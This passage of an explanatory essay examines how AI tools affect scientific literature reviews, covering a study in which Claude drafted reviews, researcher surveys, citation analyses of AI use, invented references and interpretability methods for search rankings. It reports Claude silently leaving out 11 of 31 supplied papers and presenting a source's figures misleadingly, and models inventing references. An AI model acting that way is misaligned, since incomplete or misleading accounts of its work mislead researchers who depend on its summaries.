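*Writing literature reviews with AI* (March 2026) looks more closely at what happens as researchers hand over more of the work. Saadi Lahlou of the London School of Economics and three colleagues chose a topic they knew, the transition to sustainable food systems, and gathered 280 papers, partly by hand and partly with AI. Two early-career members of the group then agreed on the 31 most relevant papers, and Claude separately selected 31.

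Only six papers were on both lists. Two random selections of 31 from 280 would share about 3.4 papers on average (31 × 31 / 280), so the overlap was not much better than chance. The researchers' list is an imperfect standard, however, because their own ratings also differed a good deal. The two researchers' agreement with each other was 0.31 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One researcher's agreement with Claude was 0.17, and the other's agreement with ChatGPT was about zero.

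Claude then used the same prompt to write a 1,500-word review from each list, without being asked for a particular slant. The review of its own selection was politically neutral and built around the best-known theory in the field. The review of the researchers' selection criticised that theory and emphasised power and colonial history.

Claude's first review recommended future research on power and on the experience of poorer countries. The papers used for the second review had already covered both subjects at length. A scientist who read only the first review might have started a project on one of them without knowing about this work.

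The second review left out 11 of the 31 papers the researchers had supplied, with no notice of the omission. Annabelle Gouttebroze, a team member, spent eight hours finding the gaps and adding the missing papers. The team judged that drafting a review from existing notes would normally have taken less time. The researchers could check the review against their own list of papers, which someone reading only the finished review would not have had.

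The same review used correct figures in a misleading way. It reported that conservation work provided less than 10% of income for 81% of participating Dutch farms, and questioned whether sustainable farming could survive in the market. The cited paper used the figures in arguing that subsidies had been essential to keep the work going. A quick search of the PDF would have confirmed the numbers.

Lahlou also ran a small test by not telling the others about a relevant theory outside the mainstream, to see whether the process would find it. It never did. People had helped with the search, so the software was not the only cause. Lahlou and his colleagues use the term "bias of ignorance" for this problem, in which nobody rates a paper that the search missed or notices its absence.

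Lahlou's knowledge of the subject also helped in later rounds. He asked Claude to improve the reviews in line with its own criticisms, and the text became steadily more radical. He eventually told Claude to tone down the style because the text went beyond his own views. A newcomer with no settled opinion might have accepted the more radical text as an accurate account of the field.

The group concluded that supervising AI well takes expertise that comes from reading the literature, which is the work AI was supposed to reduce. They still recommend it for sorting large numbers of papers and choosing which to read closely. The study covered only one topic, and the researchers judged reviews they had helped produce. They mainly used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since surpassed. A better model would probably omit fewer of the papers it receives, but different selections of papers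 could still lead it to different accounts of a field.

### What larger surveys add

*Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) describes a pre-ChatGPT survey of 253 people who conduct systematic reviews, assess health technologies or write guidelines. Of these, 89% had used an automation tool, most often to screen papers, and most said it had saved time. Yet reviewers frequently abandoned the tools. The biggest barrier was not knowing enough about how well a given tool performed. They wanted a track record, which Durán and Formanek think users need and which a diagram of the model's workings would not have provided.

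Recent surveys are much larger, but most come from publishers, which have a commercial interest in the answers. Wiley published results in *AI Adoption Jumps to 84% Among Researchers*, and Elsevier in *Elsevier's global survey of 3,000 researchers reveals less than half have time* (2025). Springer Nature worked with Fudan University and the Shanghai Academy of AI for Science on the survey behind *Early-career researchers lead shift towards AI-first discovery in research workflows* (2026). Springer Nature's journal Nature also ran a poll in 2026. BizPac Review's *Scientists feel super negative about AI, new poll finds* (2026) gives the exact number of respondents.

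| Sponsor | Respondents | Use of AI | Concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiley (August 2025) | 2,430 | 84% use it; 62% for research and publication tasks | 64% worry about inaccuracies and hallucinations |
| Elsevier (2025) | Over 3,200 | 58% use it at work | 39% call AI tools unreliable; 22% call them trustworthy |
| Springer Nature and partners (March 2026) | 10,480 | Nearly 50% often use it for gathering information and editing | Accuracy and reliability of recommendations |
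| Nature (2026) | 1,907 | Almost 60% fear falling behind without it | 63% say the risks of using it on data and literature outweigh the benefits |

The highest figures for AI use exaggerate how many researchers find papers with it, because they also count people who only use ChatGPT to correct their grammar. Elsevier reports that 61% use AI to find and summarise research and 51% for literature reviews. Since only 58% of respondents use AI at all, these are presumably percentages of users, or about 35% and 30% of everyone surveyed. In another Springer Nature survey, *AI for content discovery and submission decisions* (2025), 23% looked for content with AI tools, while 65% used specialist search engines such as Google Scholar. That survey had 3,825 respondents, and most of the AI users also searched in traditional ways, according to the Kharkiv Polytechnic Institute library's *Report on the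 Use of Artificial Intelligence by Researchers from Springer Nature*.

Researchers use general assistants more than specialised literature tools. In Wiley's survey, 80% used mainstream products such as ChatGPT and 25% used AI research assistants. In Springer Nature's 2026 survey, general-purpose models made up 75.9% of the tools that respondents named. Documentation from Elicit or Ai2, however thorough, doesn't help scientists who use a general chatbot instead.

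Between 2024 and 2025, the share of Wiley's respondents who used AI rose from 57% to 84%, even as the share worried about inaccuracies and hallucinations rose from 51% to 64%. Wiley attributes the added caution to experience, which is plausible. The fear of being left behind, reported in Nature's poll, may be one reason people use tools they doubt. None of the announcements from Wiley, Elsevier and Springer Nature mentions the risk that a tool will miss relevant papers.

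Those three announcements also don't give the share of users who check an answer against its sources. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) come closer in *Science at the Frontier*, which analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists on a ChatGPT plan for academics. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. On average, scientists followed up on about a third of their requests by asking for clarification, checking or revision. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when a request needed more expertise.

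Scientists may check more or less than a third of what they receive, because a request to reword a paragraph counts as a follow-up, while opening the cited paper in another window leaves no trace in the chat. Liao, Shan and Chatterji all work for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Scientists who join such a plan may also be keener on AI than their colleagues. Still, logs record behaviour, whereas people who answer a survey or an interviewer may describe the habits they think they should have. The think-aloud participants were also at work, but having a researcher listening may have made them check more than usual.

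### People who learn research with AI

Many participants in the think-aloud study had started their doctorates before AI tools were widely available and had learned to do research without them. They could recognise a well-known author or an irrelevant citation because they had spent years reading. An associate professor in the study worried that students would not know whether a piece of information applied to their problem. Gautam and colleagues add that newcomers may find it hard even to write a precise enough prompt.

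The newest researchers are among the heavier users of AI. In Springer Nature's 2026 survey, about 48% of those with less than three years' experience often used it for gathering information and editing, compared with 34% of those with 20 years or more. If the overall figure of nearly 50% comes from the same question, mid-career researchers must use AI at least as often as beginners, and the divide is mostly between the most senior researchers and everyone else.

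Beginners are probably more at risk, but the evidence is thin. None of these studies compared people who learned to do research before AI tools with people who learned afterwards. The reading experiment by Liu, Christian and colleagues found that people did worse on their own just after using AI, but it lasted only minutes and did not involve research training. The professor's remark about students is only an informed opinion. Beginners in 2015 also did not know which papers Google Scholar had failed to show them, but like beginners now, they had supervisors and referees to tell them.

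Experience also protects researchers only in the field where they gained it. The pharmacologist may notice that a trial of a memory drug is missing, but still be a beginner when her question leads into sleep research. Her knowledge of her own field will also become outdated if she starts reading summaries instead of the papers. In ten years she may still trust a list because it includes the leading names of 2026.

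## Traces of AI use in published papers

Interviews and think-aloud sessions reach a few dozen researchers at most, while there are millions of published papers, and nearly all of them end with a list of references. From these lists, anyone can work out how old the cited papers are, how often other scientists have cited them, how many fields they come from and whether they exist. But the lists don't show who read the papers or what the author left out. If the pharmacologist cites paper A but not paper B, nobody can tell from her list whether she thought B was a poor study or had never heard of it.

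Long before AI could suggest papers, scientists were citing ones they had not read. Unread references in today's papers therefore prove little about AI unless they have become more common.

### Copied misprints before AI

In 2002, Simkin and Roychowdhury's *Read before you cite!* used misprints to estimate how many authors had read the papers they cited. Authors who copy a reference from someone else's list also copy its misprints. A famous 1973 physics paper had about 4,300 citations, of which 196 contained a misprint. There were only 45 different misprints, and one of them appeared 78 times. It is very unlikely that 78 authors made the same mistake independently.

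Suppose that the first author to make each misprint had looked at the original paper, and that everyone who repeated it had not. Then 45 of the 196, or 23%, had looked. But some of the 45 probably made their slip while copying, so Simkin and Roychowdhury modelled the process. Each new author finds the paper in an earlier reference list, then either consults the original, with probability R, or copies the reference. In both cases the author may add a fresh misprint. With N citations, T misprints in total and D different ones, this gives:

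R = (D / T) × (N − T) / (N − D) = (45 / 196) × (4,104 / 4,255) ≈ 0.22

A version that allowed for the time misprints take to accumulate gave 17%, and the final estimate was about 20%. *Stochastic modeling of citation slips* extended the method to twelve well-known papers and concluded that authors copy 70% to 90% of their citations from other reference lists.

A scientist who copies a reference may still have read the paper. *Sloppy Science*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, objected that a scientist can read a paper one day and look up its details somewhere else on another. Simkin and Roychowdhury conceded that they could not rigorously prove that copiers hadn't read the paper, but thought it the most natural assumption. According to the US Office of Research Integrity (ORI, 2003), a physicist who had studied citation statistics thought 50% a better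 estimate than 20%.

Some repeated misprints also came from authors who reused their own faulty reference. Allowing for these raised the simple estimate of how many citing authors had read the paper from 23% to 29%. The share is lowest for famous papers, because an author is more likely to find a little-cited paper directly than through someone else's reference list. Simkin and Roychowdhury put the share at about a third for the literature in general.

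Even that figure is generous, because it includes as readers anyone who took the reference from a trusted database. The pharmacologist could import an error-free reference from PubMed without opening the paper, and so could an AI tool. The misprint method would therefore miss most unread papers in a modern reference list. The method does show that careless citing was common before AI and that it favoured papers that were already famous, because authors have more chances to copy a reference that appears in many lists.

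### Did online journals narrow science?

Scientists had earlier disputed whether a new way of searching had narrowed what they cite. James Evans, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, combined citation records from 1945 to 2005 with data on when journals put their issues online. In *Electronic Publication and the Narrowing of Science and Scholarship* (2008), he compared each journal with itself as more of its issues became available. One more year of free online issues was associated with a 14% drop in the number of different articles cited. For an average journal, the model predicted that 15 more years online, both free and by subscription, would cut the average age of the work its authors cited from 5.6 years to less than 4.5.

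Evans thought that leafing through printed volumes led researchers to work they weren't looking for, while online searches and links took them straight to what their colleagues already considered important. The Scholarly Kitchen (2008) likewise blamed the tools that came with online access, such as ranking by citation count, rather than the access itself. Evans's argument is therefore a close forerunner of the worry about AI, although he studied data on availability and citations and did not observe anyone searching.

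Within months, Larivière, Gingras and Archambault (2008) replied with *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900–2007*, which showed that scientists were spreading their citations over more papers. In medicine, 80% of citations went to 24% of papers in 1990 and to 33% of papers in 2005. They admitted that they had not tested the effect of online availability. Their finding is compatible with Evans's, because he agreed that scientists cited more articles every year but claimed that the number would have risen faster if the journals had not gone online.

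McCabe and Snyder (2015), in *Does Online Availability Increase Citations?*, cast more serious doubt on Evans's estimate. In economics and business journals, the enormous effects of online access that earlier studies had found disappeared once they controlled for the quality of each article, though other fields may differ. The Scholarly Kitchen (2011) described an earlier round of their work, on nearly 260,000 articles, as refuting Evans's claim that online access concentrates citations on fewer, more recent articles.

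Whether citations appear to be growing more concentrated also depends on whether analysts count uncited papers. Kozlowski, Andersen and Larivière (2023), in *Uncited articles and their effect on the concentration of citations*, found that concentration fell by 5% to 8% between 1980 and 2020 when they included uncited papers, but rose by 4% to 7% when they worked backward from reference lists, which leave those papers out. Analyses based on reference lists therefore miss the decline in the number of uncited papers.

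### AI methods and narrower research

Evans also co-authored the best-known study of whether AI narrows science, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, January 2026). The study examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences. A language model identified 310,957 of them as using AI, based on their titles and abstracts.

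To compare the range of topics, Hao and colleagues turned each paper's title and abstract into an embedding of 768 numbers. They drew samples of AI papers and of other papers, and measured the distance from each sample's average position to its farthest paper. The median distance was 4.63% shorter for the AI papers. They describe this as a 4.63% reduction in the volume of topics, but it is a distance, and a field could lose many topics without its farthest paper moving. A separate measure of how evenly papers were spread also showed AI research clustering on fewer problems.

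In this study, papers that cited the same earlier work cited each other 22% less often when that work used AI. Scientists who followed up an AI paper tended to cite it without taking much notice of one another's work.

These findings fit Messeri and Crockett's prediction that the kinds of research AI makes easier will crowd out others, but they reveal little about literature tools. The papers mostly used AI to analyse data, with methods such as support vector machines and convolutional neural networks. A pharmacologist who used a neural network to read brain scans would count as an AI user even if she found all her references by hand, while one who relied entirely on Scholar QA for her reading but analysed her trial with ordinary statistics would not. Hao and colleagues' analysis suggests that data are a major cause of the narrowing, since AI research gathers where data are plentiful.

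### Broader reading after Bing Chat

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, came closer to measuring the effect of AI search. They had records of 246 million views and downloads on arXiv, a website where scientists post preprints (papers not yet peer reviewed). The records showed whether a visitor came from Google or Bing. In February 2023 Microsoft added Bing Chat, an AI search tool that ran on GPT-4, to Bing, so Kusumegi and colleagues could compare what Bing's users opened before and after.

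Reading habits might have changed that year for other reasons, so the Google visitors serve as a comparison group. In an invented example, Bing users open 10 books per thousand documents before the launch and 14 afterwards, while Google users go from 10 to 11. The Bing rate rises by a factor of 1.4 and the Google rate by 1.1. Dividing 1.4 by 1.1 gives about 1.27, so Bing users opened about 27% more books than the trend among Google users would predict.

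The real figure was 26.3%. Bing users also opened papers that were slightly newer, with a median age 0.18 years lower, and had fewer citations. The records don't show who used the chat feature and who clicked on an ordinary Bing result, or whether users read the documents they opened. But this is one of the few large studies that concern searching.

Kusumegi and colleagues also studied reference lists. They counted authors as AI users from the first time one of their abstracts resembled text that GPT-3.5 had rewritten, and compared the AI users' references before and after that point with those of similar authors who showed no such signs. The AI users became 11.9% more likely to cite books. The works they cited were 0.38 years newer and had been cited slightly less often. The changes were clearest on arXiv. On SSRN, an archive for social science and law, the differences in books and in citation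 counts could have been due to chance. The data end in mid-2024, before deep research tools were available.

*LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, August 2026) reported a similar pattern in 69,209 health informatics papers. Papers with AI-like abstracts had more references than other recent papers, and those references covered more varied topics. But the papers themselves covered fewer topics and stayed closer to their centre. So a paper can cite a wider literature while asking a more conventional question.

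Feng and colleagues warn that a longer and more diverse bibliography doesn't necessarily mean deeper synthesis, because authors can add references that have little to do with their argument. The pharmacologist might cite two sleep studies that her tool suggested and know only what their abstracts say. This would make her references more diverse without necessarily improving her understanding of sleep research. The AI-assisted papers in the study also involved more collaboration between continents, and a more varied group of authors could produce a more varied bibliography without AI.

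### Differences that predate ChatGPT

People who take up AI may already have had different citing habits. *Earlier citation practices are linked to signs of artificial intelligence use* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) followed 71,133 authors who published every year from 2023 to 2026. It compared those whose abstracts consistently showed fewer signs of AI than expected with those whose abstracts consistently showed at least as many as expected.

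| Period | Average age of references, fewer signs of AI | Average age of references, more signs of AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2023 | 10.50 years | 9.75 years | 0.75 years |
| 2025–2026 | 10.60 years | 9.01 years | 1.59 years |

Nearly half of the later gap existed before 2023. By then, the authors with more signs of AI use had also drawn on more subfields and returned less often to papers they had cited before. An analyst who looked only at recent papers would attribute all of these differences to AI.

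Kusumegi and colleagues partly avoid the problem by comparing authors' later work with their earlier work. Feng and colleagues compare different papers, so their result is more exposed to it. Still, the gaps in Chen and colleagues' data grew after 2023. AI may have contributed, or the gaps may already have been growing.

The methods for detecting AI use are also open to doubt. In *AI-assisted writing and the reorganization of scientific knowledge*, Yan and Ni (2026) measured how much of the text in about two million papers resembled AI writing, and compared papers by the same author in the same field. Papers with more AI-like text already cited a wider mix of fields in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, so some of the link between AI-like text and wider citation must come from writing style or older software. By 2024 the link was about a third as strong. Yan and Ni think AI may be helping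 authors combine sources close to their own field, which would not show up as a wider mix of fields.

### Why audits and published papers disagree

The studies counted different things as AI use and made different comparisons, so these findings may not contradict the audits, in which language models selected older or more popular papers than human authors did.

| Study | What counted as AI use | Compared with | Result |
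|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | AI methods in the research | Other papers | Narrower range of topics |
| Kusumegi and colleagues, visits | Arriving from Bing after Bing Chat's launch | Arriving from Google | More books; newer, less-cited papers |
| Kusumegi and colleagues, references | AI-like abstracts | The same authors earlier, and similar non-users | More books; newer, slightly less-cited papers |
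| Feng and colleagues | AI-like abstracts | Other papers | More references, more varied topics |
| Yan and Ni | AI-like text | The same authors in the same field | Wider mix of fields, but a weaker link after 2023 |
| Liu and colleagues | Models filling gaps from memory | The human author's choice | Older, more-cited papers |

Access to a search engine probably explains much of the disagreement. A model without search can only name papers it learned about in training, which tend to be those that many other texts mention. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, only 40% to 82% of the models' references matched a real paper in the database, compared with 87% of the human authors' references, and the comparison of popularity used only the matched ones. A model that searches can find a paper from last month. *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* found that 56 of the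 262 references in one set of Asta's reports had more than 100 citations, but 28 had none. Many were also recent.

However, searching doesn't remove a model's own preferences. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models random sets of 30 real papers on one machine-learning topic and let them cite at most ten. They hid the journals and citation counts, replaced the author names with invented ones and shuffled the dates, so the models could not simply pick famous work. The most-cited tenth of the papers still received 23% to 30% of the citations, compared with 16% expected from random choice. Models from three companies largely favoured the same papers.

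Eight human experts showed no comparable shared preference, though one of them did most of the work. In trial runs without the limit of ten, the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers and showed no detectable preference for particular papers. The longer reference lists that Feng and colleagues observed could therefore make such a preference harder to see.

A shared preference could also narrow a whole field while each scientist reads more widely. Suppose three pharmacologists each cite ten papers, and three of those appear on all three lists. If the rest don't overlap, they cite 24 different papers in total (3 + 3 × 7). After they all start using the same tool, each cites 14 papers, but ten of those appear on all three lists. Every list is longer, yet together they cite only 22 different papers (10 + 3 × 4). Kusumegi and colleagues measured each author separately, so they would record the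 longer, more varied lists. Hao and colleagues looked at whole fields, but they studied AI methods. None of these studies measured how much the reference lists of people who use the same literature tool overlap.

Published references also depend on human choice. An audit includes every paper the model picks, whereas an author has usually had the chance to reject a reference before publication. The pharmacologist might ask for twenty papers, recognise the five famous ones and cite only the newer ones she hadn't seen. Her references would then look newer and less famous than the tool's full output.

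Finally, nearly all the studies of reference lists infer AI use from a paper's prose. A scientist who asks ChatGPT to correct her English but finds all her papers by hand counts as an AI user, while one who relies on Elicit but writes every sentence himself doesn't. These errors would usually make a real effect look smaller, but the difference between the groups could also come from something else that goes with AI-like prose, as the 2021 figures suggest. On the present evidence, AI search seems to have led some people to less familiar papers, and the fear that it would send everyone to the classics looks too strong. It is still unclear whether AI search narrows fields as a whole.

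### References to papers that do not exist

Invented references are a much clearer trace. For *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (May 2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four collections. Software found 95.1% of the referenced titles in two large indexes, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. A language model then removed items that weren't academic works, such as web pages, and cleaned up titles that the software had extracted badly. After another search of the indexes, 1.54% remained unmatched, and the team looked for these in Google Scholar.

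Some real works still had no match, perhaps because they appeared in an obscure journal. Such failures also happened before language models, and their rate was fairly stable until late 2022. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the earlier rate as a baseline and counted only the increase above it. If 1.0% of a collection's references had no match before ChatGPT and 1.4% had none afterwards, they would estimate that 0.4% were invented. This avoids blaming AI for ordinary errors, but they could not tell which references were invented.

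| Collection | Contents | Estimated non-existent references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Preprints, mainly in physics, mathematics and computing | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Preprints in biology | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Preprints in social science, law and the humanities | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Published, peer-reviewed papers, mainly biomedical | 0.27% | 8,140 |

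If the trends continued to the end of the year, the four collections gained 146,932 such references in 2025. This is probably an underestimate, because Zhao and colleagues accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it, and some invented titles have already spread through citations. The increase was greater in fields with more AI-like writing, which makes explanations other than AI use less likely.

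The misprint study could not rule out that an author had read the paper and copied only the reference. An invented title mostly rules this out, because nobody can have read a paper that does not exist. A scientist could still have read a real paper and then let a chatbot garble its title while formatting her reference list. Zhao and colleagues' matching tolerated small differences in spelling, but it would not match a title that the chatbot had completely rewritten.

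Most of the affected papers contained only a few invented references among many real ones, so a few fraudulent authors can't account for the whole increase. Small teams and inexperienced authors were more likely to cite invented references. On arXiv, the last authors on affected papers had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than those on comparable papers. This supports the suspicion that beginners are more at risk, although they may just use AI more. Referees seldom caught the errors. When Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints to their published versions, 85% of the invented references were still there.

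The real references in these papers also leaned toward prominent authors, which seems to contradict the Bing Chat study, even though four researchers worked on both. Differences in how people used AI may explain this. Someone who leaves an invented reference in her paper has probably accepted other suggestions without checking them, so her list will be closer to what the model produced. AI users in general include many who check the suggestions and choose among them. The two studies also measured slightly different things, since a prominent author can write a little-cited paper.

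Invented references are only some of the references that scientists cite without reading, and the number of real ones depends on the tool. If a model invents one in five of the references it offers, and authors paste them in unchecked, they cite four real papers for each invented one. The 0.39% of invented references on arXiv would then imply that another 1.6% of references were real papers that authors had accepted in the same way. If a better model invents only one in 100, the same 0.39% would imply almost 39%. As tools stop inventing papers, this evidence of careless citing will become rarer, whether or not scientists read more of what they cite.

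## Methods for explaining a ranking or an AI-written answer

A user who doubts an AI literature tool may want to know why it ranked a paper where it did, or which source a sentence in its answer came from. Computer scientists have developed methods for answering both questions as part of interpretability, the study of why a model gave a particular output. A faithful explanation describes what actually produced the output, and it may sound less convincing than an invented one.

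### Splitting a score into parts

Cosine similarity is a sum, so it is easy to split into parts. In the earlier example, the query was at (0.6, 0.8), where the first number stood for a drug's harms and the second for its benefits. Paper A scored 0.96, with 0.48 from harms and 0.48 from benefits. Paper B's 0.60 came entirely from harms, and paper C's 0.80 entirely from benefits. The pharmacologist could see that B fell below the cutoff because it had nothing on benefits, and decide that this was a bad reason to leave it out.

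Contributions explain a score only if the dimensions have meanings. A real embedding of 1,024 numbers gives 1,024 contributions, and nobody knows what any of them measures. The contributions also depend on an arbitrary choice of axes. Rotating the axes so that the first one pointed along the query would change the query to (1, 0) and paper A to (0.96, −0.28). The scores and ranking would stay the same, but all of paper A's 0.96 would now come from the first number.

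### Scores made of words

One solution is to use dimensions that already have names. SPLADE, a method of learned sparse retrieval, gives each text a weight for every entry in a vocabulary of about 30,000 words and word fragments. A neural network sets the weights, and nearly all of them are zero, hence "sparse". Unlike BM25, SPLADE can give weight to words that the text doesn't contain. For example, a paper that discusses only "amnesia" might also get some weight for "memory".

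| Word | Weight in query | Weight in paper | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| amnesia | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.90 |
| memory | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.48 |
| drug | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Total | | | 1.78 |

The pharmacologist would learn that half of the paper's score came from "amnesia", a word she may never have typed. She still wouldn't know why the network gave the paper 0.4 for "memory" rather than 0.9.

ColBERT keeps a separate embedding for each word or fragment. For every word in the query, it finds the most similar word in the paper, then adds up these best similarities. If "memory" matches "recall" at 0.8 and "drug" matches "compound" at 0.7, the paper scores 1.5. An interface could highlight the matching pairs, but each similarity comes from comparing two unlabelled embeddings, so the highlights wouldn't explain why the model treats two words as similar.

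Search with readable dimensions gives somewhat worse results, though the loss is smaller than one might expect. In *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, Park, Kim and Ko (2025) compared several methods on questions people typed into a web search engine. Each question scored 1 if the first relevant passage was at the top of the method's list, 1/2 if it was second, 1/3 if it was third, and so on, or 0 if it was below tenth place. BM25 averaged 0.183, a version of SPLADE 0.340, and the embedding model SimLM 0.411.

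Single words can also be too small a unit for explaining a ranking. That version of SPLADE gave each passage about 92 weighted words on average, and a user still has to work out which ideas those words represent together. In *Xetrieval*, Cai, Bai and colleagues (2026) make this objection to word-level explanations in general.

### Turning an embedding into named features

Sparse autoencoders look for meaningful dimensions in an embedding that seems to have none. An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its input after converting it into some other form. In a sparse autoencoder, that other form is a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, trained one for medical literature. In their main example, it works like this:

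1. An ordinary embedding model turns a text into 1,024 numbers.
2. An encoder converts these into 3,072 numbers, one for each feature that the autoencoder can use.
3. The software keeps the 64 largest numbers and sets the others to zero.
4. A decoder rebuilds the embedding from the 64 active features. Each feature has its own direction, and the decoder adds these up in proportion to their strength.

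If x is the original embedding and x̂ the rebuilt one, training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make ‖x − x̂‖², the sum of the squared differences between their numbers, as small as possible. With only 64 features per text, the autoencoder does best if each feature captures something that many texts share, such as kidney stones. Bouchacourt and Brison also wanted the features to be good for searching, so they added a second term:

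loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × contrastive loss

The contrastive loss is low when a query's features resemble those of its relevant documents more than those of other documents. The number λ sets the weight of this loss.

The features have no names at first. A language model reads the five passages and five queries that activate a feature most strongly, along with two passages that don't activate it, and writes a label and a short description. A language model then tests the description by using it alone to predict whether other texts will activate the feature.

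Splitting a score into parts becomes informative when the features have names. One of Bouchacourt and Brison's queries was about how kidney stones affect quality of life. For two of the passages, the table shows each feature's strength in the query multiplied by its strength in the passage. It includes the four features that most separated the two passages.

| Feature | Passage ranked 1st | Passage ranked 6th |
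|---|---|---|
| Quality of life | 0.581 × 0.514 = 0.299 | 0.581 × 0.317 = 0.184 |
| Kidney stones | 0.502 × 0.486 = 0.244 | 0.502 × 0.340 = 0.171 |
| Kidney disease | 0.255 × 0.078 = 0.020 | 0.255 × 0.270 = 0.069 |
| Pandemic impact | 0.226 × 0.139 = 0.031 | 0.226 × 0 = 0 |
| Total | 0.594 | 0.424 |

These four features account for about three-quarters of each passage's score. The first passage answered the question, while the sixth was about another disease and mentioned stone patients only as a subgroup. The label "Pandemic impact" is odd because the question had nothing to do with a pandemic. The feature probably responds to impacts on people's lives more generally, and the language model named it after the examples it was given. A user who took the label literally would get a wrong explanation.

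A second query shows how features can explain a mistake. The query was about the laboratory monitoring newborns need if they take oral retinoids, which are drugs related to vitamin A. A passage about acne patients ranked fourth because its features for "laboratory", "retinoids" and "surveillance" were strong, even though its feature for "infant health" was zero. The passage with the answer ranked 23rd. It listed the blood tests and how often to do them, but never used the words "laboratory" or "monitoring".

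A pharmacologist who saw this could search again with more emphasis on infants. But Bouchacourt and Brison knew which passage to examine because it was labeled highly relevant in their dataset. The pharmacologist would have no such label, and little reason to ask about the passage ranked 23rd.

### How much search quality and meaning survive

O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) were early to try this method on scientific papers. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, they trained autoencoders on embeddings of 272,000 astronomy abstracts and 153,000 computer science abstracts. GPT-4o named the features, and a smaller model predicted from the names which abstracts would activate them. The researchers then used the features to steer searches. For example, a user could turn "infant health" up and "surveillance" down without retyping the query. To test this, a language model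 tried to identify the changed features from the search results. At one particular level of similarity to the original query, it was about 20% more accurate when the features had been adjusted directly than when another model had reworded the query.

Park and colleagues measured how well rebuilt embeddings worked for search, which O'Neill and colleagues did not. With 32 active features per text, the rebuilt SimLM embeddings kept 80% of the original's score on web questions, and with 128 they kept 90%. But the features were harder to interpret with 128. When GPT-4.1 mini was given nine passages that strongly activated a feature and one that did not, it picked the odd one out 86% of the time with 32 active features and 76% with 128.

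The measures in the table differ between studies, so the rows are not directly comparable.

| Study | Texts | Search quality compared with the original embeddings | Test of the features |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Neill and colleagues | Astronomy and computer science abstracts | Not measured | Median correlation between predicted and actual activation: 0.85–0.98 in astronomy, 0.65–0.71 in computer science |
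| Park and colleagues | Web passages | 80% (32 features), 90% (128 features) | Odd one out found: 86% and 76% |
| Bouchacourt and Brison | The medical collection used for training | 108% (64 features) | Average correlation: 0.44 |
| Bouchacourt and Brison | Five other collections | 65–89% (64 features) | Average correlation: 0.23–0.33 |

The last two rows are a concern for anyone who wants to build this into a literature tool. Search improved on the medical collection used for training, because the contrastive loss had trained the autoencoder to recognize what counted as relevant there. On the other collections, search got worse and the descriptions predicted less. Using 256 active features reduced most of the losses in search quality and beat the original on two collections, but the tests of meaning in the table used 64. A tool that covers every field would need features that keep their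 meaning across fields.

Bouchacourt and Brison asked five medical experts to judge, from descriptions of features, whether each feature would be active on a given passage. The experts' average answer was right for 27 of 30 features. These 30 were drawn from the 60 with the best automatic scores, out of 3,072, so the result is weak evidence about a typical feature.

Park and colleagues showed people two passages with their features and asked which one the search model had ranked higher. They were right 90% to 94% of the time. Nobody did the task without the features, so some of this success could have come from reading the passages. But in one version, the model had ranked an irrelevant passage above a relevant one, so anyone who chose the more relevant passage would have been wrong. People still got 92% right, so the features evidently helped them predict the model's mistakes.

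A good description of the features can still fail to explain the ranking faithfully. If a tool still ranks papers with the original embeddings, the features describe a rebuilt copy of those embeddings, which ranks papers somewhat differently. Cai and colleagues therefore tested whether the features affected the original scores. They removed the part of a document's embedding that corresponded to the features it shared with the query. The document's similarity to the query fell on all seven datasets, but it didn't fall when they removed features the document didn't share with the query. This supports the explanation as a whole, but it doesn't confirm each label, because they removed the features as a group.

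Xetrieval also produced more specific labels. For a query about Marx's account of profit, an ordinary sparse autoencoder's explanation of a match was the feature "Detailed explanations of concepts", which would fit almost any textbook. Xetrieval's features included "Surplus value and capitalist profit". To get such features, Cai and colleagues trained small networks to predict the embedding a document would have if it were rewritten as a summary, a statement of its uses, or a set of questions and answers. The surplus-value feature was active only in these predicted embeddings, not in the original one, so it explains the original match less directly.

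A tool could avoid the gap between explanation and calculation by ranking papers with the features themselves. Park and colleagues built such a search engine, which scored 0.368, between the scores for SPLADE and the full embeddings. A breakdown of a paper's score by feature would be faithful because the engine adds up the features' contributions to get that score, although the feature labels could still be wrong.

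None of this explains a reranker like the one Scholar QA uses after its embedding search. A list of features would explain how a paper reached the reranker but not where the reranker placed it. To explain that placement, a developer could delete one sentence of the passage at a time and see how far the reranker's score falls. The main methods for tracing an AI-written answer to its sources use the same idea.

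### Removing sources to see what changes

A citation can point to a source that supports a sentence or to the source that led the model to write it. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that misreads a source. No source then supports what the model wrote, but a search for the cause leads to the passage it misread. If a synthesis gave the pharmacologist a dose ten times too high, finding that passage would help her correct it.

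The simplest way to find which source led an AI tool to write a sentence is to remove one source at a time and measure how much the sentence's probability changes. A language model gives a probability to each word it might write next, and multiplying the probabilities of the words in a sentence gives the probability of the whole sentence. In an invented example, a tool fetched three papers and wrote "The drug impairs word recall." The test would recalculate the probability of that sentence three times, leaving out a different paper each time.

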